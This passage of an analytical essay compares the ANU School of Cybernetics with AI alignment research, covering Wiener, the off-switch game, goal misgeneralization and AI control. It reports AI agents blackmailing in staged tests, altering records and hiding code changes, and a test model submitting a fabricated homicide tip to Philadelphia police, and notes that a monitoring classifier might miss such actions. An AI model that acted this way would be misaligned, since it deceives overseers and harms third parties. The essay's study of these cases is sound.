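### What the School's questions add

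This mathematics starts after someone has decided what to predict, whom to measure and whether to use a model at all. If a company retrained the smart irrigation scheduler on data from the farm, its predictions could stabilize while the river kept losing water. A bank's model can be stable and accurate while borrowers go bankrupt, because it correctly predicts defaults that the bank's own interest rates helped to cause. The School also asks about intent, so its analysis includes what happens to the borrower.

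They would also help with the two videos. Setting ε to 1.2 for one and 0.5 for the other is a business decision, and the equation works the same whatever the reason. An engineer can measure the difference, but finding out why the platform favours its own video means asking about contracts, ownership and advertising. Performative prediction can represent the people and technology in Bell's systems, but it covers the natural environment only if somebody has already included it in the data.

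Machine learning research has begun to cover some of the social side. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response to a model depend on the current state of the population. Their framework can represent groups that gain information and resources at different speeds, such as loan applicants who can or can't afford advice on what the bank rewards. Quantitative methods can therefore deal with inequality too, though someone still has to notice which groups matter before anyone can model them.

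A machine-learning researcher could reasonably object that the School's questions can't be proved wrong. In the *Garran Oration 2021*, Bell said that approaching the future requires people to tell stories about it and actively disrupt the present. Stories can motivate people, but they rarely rule out any outcome. Someone could use the School's questions to make an excellent list of the viewers, film-makers, advertisers and data centres around a video platform without saying whether the platform's predictions will settle at 20 or diverge. Earlier cyberneticians did make predictions that could be wrong, as when Wiener and Rosenblueth calculated a rhythm for the cat's muscle.

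The best reply is that the questions are a method, and people can test a method by its results. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), of Delft University of Technology, have begun to do this. In *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, they used cybernetics to build a procedure for designing AI that improves wellbeing. Designers study the context, decide how to measure wellbeing there, and design and implement a change, measuring throughout so they can correct the design. Experts rated the designs that novices produced with the method moderately high on feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of the promised benefits.

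This is more testing than the School's own framework has had, but the experts were judging design concepts, so it is still unknown whether anyone's wellbeing improved. Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly. This is the same delay problem as the heater's, and it could make a well-meant feedback loop unstable. A cybernetic design team should be able to say how often the system can safely adjust itself, given how long wellbeing takes to respond.

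### Principles and system maps

AI ethics starts from duties. Its great strength is that its principles can become rules that give a person a claim against an organisation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper for an Australian ethics framework, describes how the Houston school district used an automated system to assess teachers and sometimes to fire them. The software was proprietary, so its workings were hidden. The teachers' union went to court, the case was settled, and the district stopped using the system. A fired teacher needs a right to challenge the decision. A diagram of the district's pupils, managers, software suppliers and budgets might have explained how the problem arose, but it would not have provided that right.

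The discussion paper came from Data61, which had helped set up the 3A Institute two years earlier. It proposed eight principles. AI should produce more benefits than costs, do no harm, obey the law, protect privacy and be fair. People should know when an algorithm affects them and be able to challenge the result, and someone should be accountable for it. The paper was a draft for public consultation, so it is a useful example of the approach but not a guide to Australian policy in 2026.

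Another case in the paper shows the limits of principles. In 2016, the Australian government published health records on its open-data site with the identifying details removed. Researchers found that they could identify individuals by combining the records with other public information, and the dataset was quickly taken down. A privacy principle explains why this was wrong, but someone checking the dataset by itself could easily have approved it, because the risk came from information other people had already published. Asking where the system's boundary was might have caught the problem, but it wouldn't have shown that identifying patients is wrong. A privacy officer and a company that wants to sell the links would see much the same map of linked datasets.

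The bank faces the same difficulty. A fairness principle forbids unfair discrimination, but the bank could respond by changing its data, model, interest rates or appeals process. To choose well, it needs to know which change will break the loop between high rates and defaults. Even then, it would still have to decide whether safer borrowers should pay more so that riskier ones can pay less.

Other researchers at ANU criticised the draft without using cybernetics. The university's Humanising Machine Intelligence project, which was separate from the 3A Institute, responded jointly with the Australian Academy of Science in *Comments on "Artificial Intelligence"*. The submission called the principles an "ad hoc aggregation" and argued that some conflict. For example, a test of net benefit allows some harm if the gains are large enough, but "do no harm" appears to allow none.

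The submission recommended regulating particular uses of AI, arguing that nobody would certify combustion engines in general when some go into leaf blowers and others into tanks. It also pointed out that most decisions about a person are a series of decisions, from national policy down to one rule applied to one case. This is close to the School's advice to study the systems that contain AI, but it gives officials a more definite next step, which is to check how existing law applies to each use and fill the gaps.

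AI ethics and systems thinking also overlap more than it first appears. Data61's draft came with a toolkit that includes regular monitoring, which should consider whether an algorithm's original goals are still relevant. This is a feedback loop with an observer who can change the goals. Van der Maden and colleagues list a group of researchers who already treat AI as a socio-technical system, including Selbst and colleagues in 2019. On this view, an assessment of ChatGPT should cover the underlying model, its interface, the company behind it, public perceptions and the ways people use it.

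The School adds to this work mainly by paying attention to change over time and to the natural world. None of the draft's eight principles mentions the environment, so an official applying them to smart irrigation would have to consider the river through the people who depend on it.

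## Where the School and alignment researchers part

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment researchers often quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people must give a machine the purpose they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the passage in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as an early statement of the alignment problem. But the same essay supports the School's view about as well.

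### Two readings of Wiener

Wiener began with a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this as evidence against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He then imagined a similar machine learning to run a "push-button" war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

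This is very close to how alignment researchers describe the problem today, in which the machine works well but the score it is given is wrong. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the war-game passage and notes a strong overlap with discussions on that online forum, where AI risk has long been a topic.

Wiener's warning about purpose, however, applied only to machines that people can't effectively interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to get the necessary information in time. A working off switch isn't enough, because human action depends on feedback. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in.

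Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory fits both the School's reading and that of alignment researchers. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An alignment researcher would point out that he wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize output. The School could reply that he would have survived the mistake if he had seen the sales figures every week.

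Bell draws on the social side of Wiener's work. In her 2020 essay, she credits him with foreseeing a feedback loop of biological, technical and human systems, and she wants to keep people in the "societal" loop as well as the technical one. She doesn't discuss his warning about purpose. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began writing and lecturing on the social and ethical challenges of cybernetics soon after the Second World War, which supports her reading. Wiener also turns to society at the end of his 1960 essay, where he describes science as a control process so slow that one scientist sees only a small part of it, and rejects the assumption that using new powers faster is always better.

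### The case for studying the model

Alignment researchers argue that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal however good the institutions around it are. This can happen because the designers chose a bad score, as in the war game, or because the system learned the wrong goal from a good score.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct throughout training. They trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Researchers could discover this only by testing the program, not by studying its owners or the rules they worked under.

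Language models raise a similar worry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. In staged scenarios, its researchers found leading models taking harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Staged scenarios can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

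Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), a group that included Russell, worked out the logic in *The Off-Switch Game*. Some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 20. Acting immediately is worth

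0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the user, who knows which case it is and allows only the good one, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that wants what the user wants will therefore leave the off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing.

This assumes that the user can stop the machine in time, which is exactly what Wiener doubted. The game can be extended to include his point. Suppose the machine starts work while the user is still checking, and a share s of the harm happens before the user can stop it. Leaving the user in charge is then worth 6 − 8s:

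| Share of harm done before the stop (s) | Value of leaving the user in charge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 |

When s is 1, the off switch is useless, and the result is the same as if the machine had acted alone. When s is above 0.75, the machine would do better to switch itself off. So even a machine with the right attitude to its user needs a fast feedback loop, and alignment research has to address the School's subject too.

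### The case for studying the system

The School holds that harm comes from how people assemble, deploy and correct a system. Bell compares AI with the railways. About 200 years ago, engineers helped make steam engines safe enough to use on a large scale, and she thinks engineers and their allies should now do the same for AI. She wants them to learn how to manage, regulate and decommission systems as well as build them.

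Railway engineers could reduce accidents with standards, inspections and better signals, and the same methods should work for a lot of AI. But a boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is there, and it can't rewrite the inspection report. Anthropic's examples of failures by AI agents include altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. This is like a heater that also records the room's temperature. If it always records the target temperature, the measured error is zero and nobody makes a correction, however cold the room gets.

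I think this is the strongest argument against relying on institutions alone, because institutions correct mistakes by using records.

The School could reasonably reply that somebody gave the agent permission to edit the log. A better design would keep the log where the agent can't change it. That would solve much of the problem, but supervisors might still be unable to understand an accurate log if it were too long or too difficult.

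In 2020, Bell deliberately limited her argument to the period before "generalised intelligence and singularity", when AI would be good enough to go into many machines and would start making imperfect decisions that affect people's lives. This limit was sensible at the time, and part of her forecast has held up well, since AI spread before anyone had settled the arguments about superintelligence.

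Setting general AI aside is much harder to defend in late 2026. General-purpose agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Companies can use the same general model in farm control software, banks and government offices, so this limit would now exclude many of the systems that the School wants people to govern.

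General agents also make the School's questions harder to answer. An engineer can list everything a lift controller is connected to before switching it on, but an agent with web access may bring new organisations into the system halfway through a task. Such agents are harder to supervise too. Wiener argued that people can prevent disasters only if their understanding of a machine keeps pace with its performance. Computers give people some help with this in mathematics, by checking formal proofs that few people could follow, but nobody has a similar checker for a river management plan.

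### A false tip in Philadelphia

The School and alignment researchers would each need to explain a small incident from 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

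Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and put it at two months, though the dates give 81 days, which is closer to three. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

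The comparison that follows is my own, and comes from neither the School nor Anthropic.

An alignment researcher would ask why the model sent the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, says the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. This explains why the model submitted a form, but not why it invented a witness. The tip mentioned seeing someone "matching the description", although the website had no description. A temporary worker with the same instructions would probably have known not to make up evidence about a murder.

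The model might have treated the page as an exercise, since its job was to perform example tasks. Or its training might have rewarded finishing a task so heavily that it rarely stopped. Researchers could test these explanations on sealed copies of the page, changing one thing at a time. If the model stops when told that the site is real and that detectives read the tips, the first explanation looks more likely. If it carries on, better instructions won't be enough.

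The School's questions lead to a different analysis. Choosing webpages at random meant that anyone with an online form could become part of the test, and the police had not agreed to take part. The police site's records correctly labeled the tip as spam, but that information had no route back to Anthropic, where someone could have stopped the test. In Wiener's signal tower, this would be a working indicator with no wire to the signalman. The police didn't know about the tip either until Anthropic told them. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, reports that police officials then met the company's representatives, so people eventually made the connection themselves.

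The two explanations fit together in a simple formula. If a test makes r runs a day, a share p of them go wrong, and T days pass before anyone corrects the problem, the expected number of bad actions is

N = r × p × T.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 runs a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong. If the first check comes after 81 days, there will have been about eight bad actions. Better training that cuts the failure rate to one in 10,000 would reduce the average number before a check to 0.8. Checking every day instead would reduce it to 0.1, and doing both would reduce it to 0.01.

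The formula works for harms that add up, such as wasted police time. It is much less useful when one action could be catastrophic, because even a day's delay is too long and p matters most. It also treats p and T as separate, but a model that hid its mistakes would increase T as well, so studying the model would be part of fixing the feedback loop.

In response, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. After other incidents, the company built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, to monitor its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. This nearly eliminates the delay for actions it recognises.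 But however quickly it acts, the classifier might well have missed the false tip, because it looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, and in Philadelphia the internet access was intended.

### Research that joins the two views

Some safety researchers have worked on both sides of this divide for years. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone can't settle what "safe" means in a complicated social setting. They draw on philosophical accounts of why words are vague. A word may have a precise meaning that nobody has found yet, different communities may use it differently, or the things it covers may not fit on a single scale.

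For example, a software tester might take "destructive" in the Philadelphia instructions to mean damaging a website, while a detective might include anything that wastes time on a murder case. More data about websites wouldn't show which of them is right. Dobbe and his colleagues want developers to create channels through which affected people can raise such problems, and to treat deliberation as a goal of AI safety in itself. Their position resembles the School's but is tied more closely to particular stages of development. If the deliberation ends without agreement, someone still has to make the decision.

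Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a broader criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*. They argued that the main technical agenda was inadequate and that only a socio-technical approach, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Seth Lazar was then a philosopher at ANU and had led the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, so one of the best-known statements of this view came from ANU but from outside the School. The editorial is persuasive about what technical work leaves out. It is less helpful for deciding how to divide effort between technical work and the study of people and institutions, and some failures, as in the coin experiment, arise inside the program.

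Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be working against its users, and design the system around it so that the work is still safe. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a strong model they treated as untrustworthy, solve programming problems, sometimes while trying to slip in hidden flaws. GPT-3.5, a weaker but trusted model, helped pick out suspicious code, and people had time to check only a little of it. The best arrangements were substantially safer than simple ones. This is cybernetic engineering under another name, with a sensor, a limited capacity for correction and an adversary inside the loop. The system is much smaller than the one the School would draw, because it includes nobody outside the company.

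Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI becomes a cheaper replacement in most of these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and may then pass laws that favour the companies further. This is circular causality on the scale of a country, and countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent.

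An alignment researcher might answer that people with truly aligned AI could ask it to warn them and help them organise. That would help, but a company that kept its workers could still lose to one that replaced them. Even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the overall result could be one that hardly anybody wanted. Of all the work from the alignment side, this argument comes closest to Bell's concern with whole systems. It can also be tested. If it is right, governments should become less responsive as they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes.

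The School has a few personal links to safety research. Angie Abdilla, one of its professors, contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. According to the School, more than 100 writers from 30 countries worked on the report. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who co-wrote the 3A Institute's chapter on trust and safety (Williams and colleagues), later joined Anthropic. With many others, he co-wrote *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way to train a model partly by having it criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. But the School and alignment researchers do not seem to have responded directly to each other's arguments in published work.
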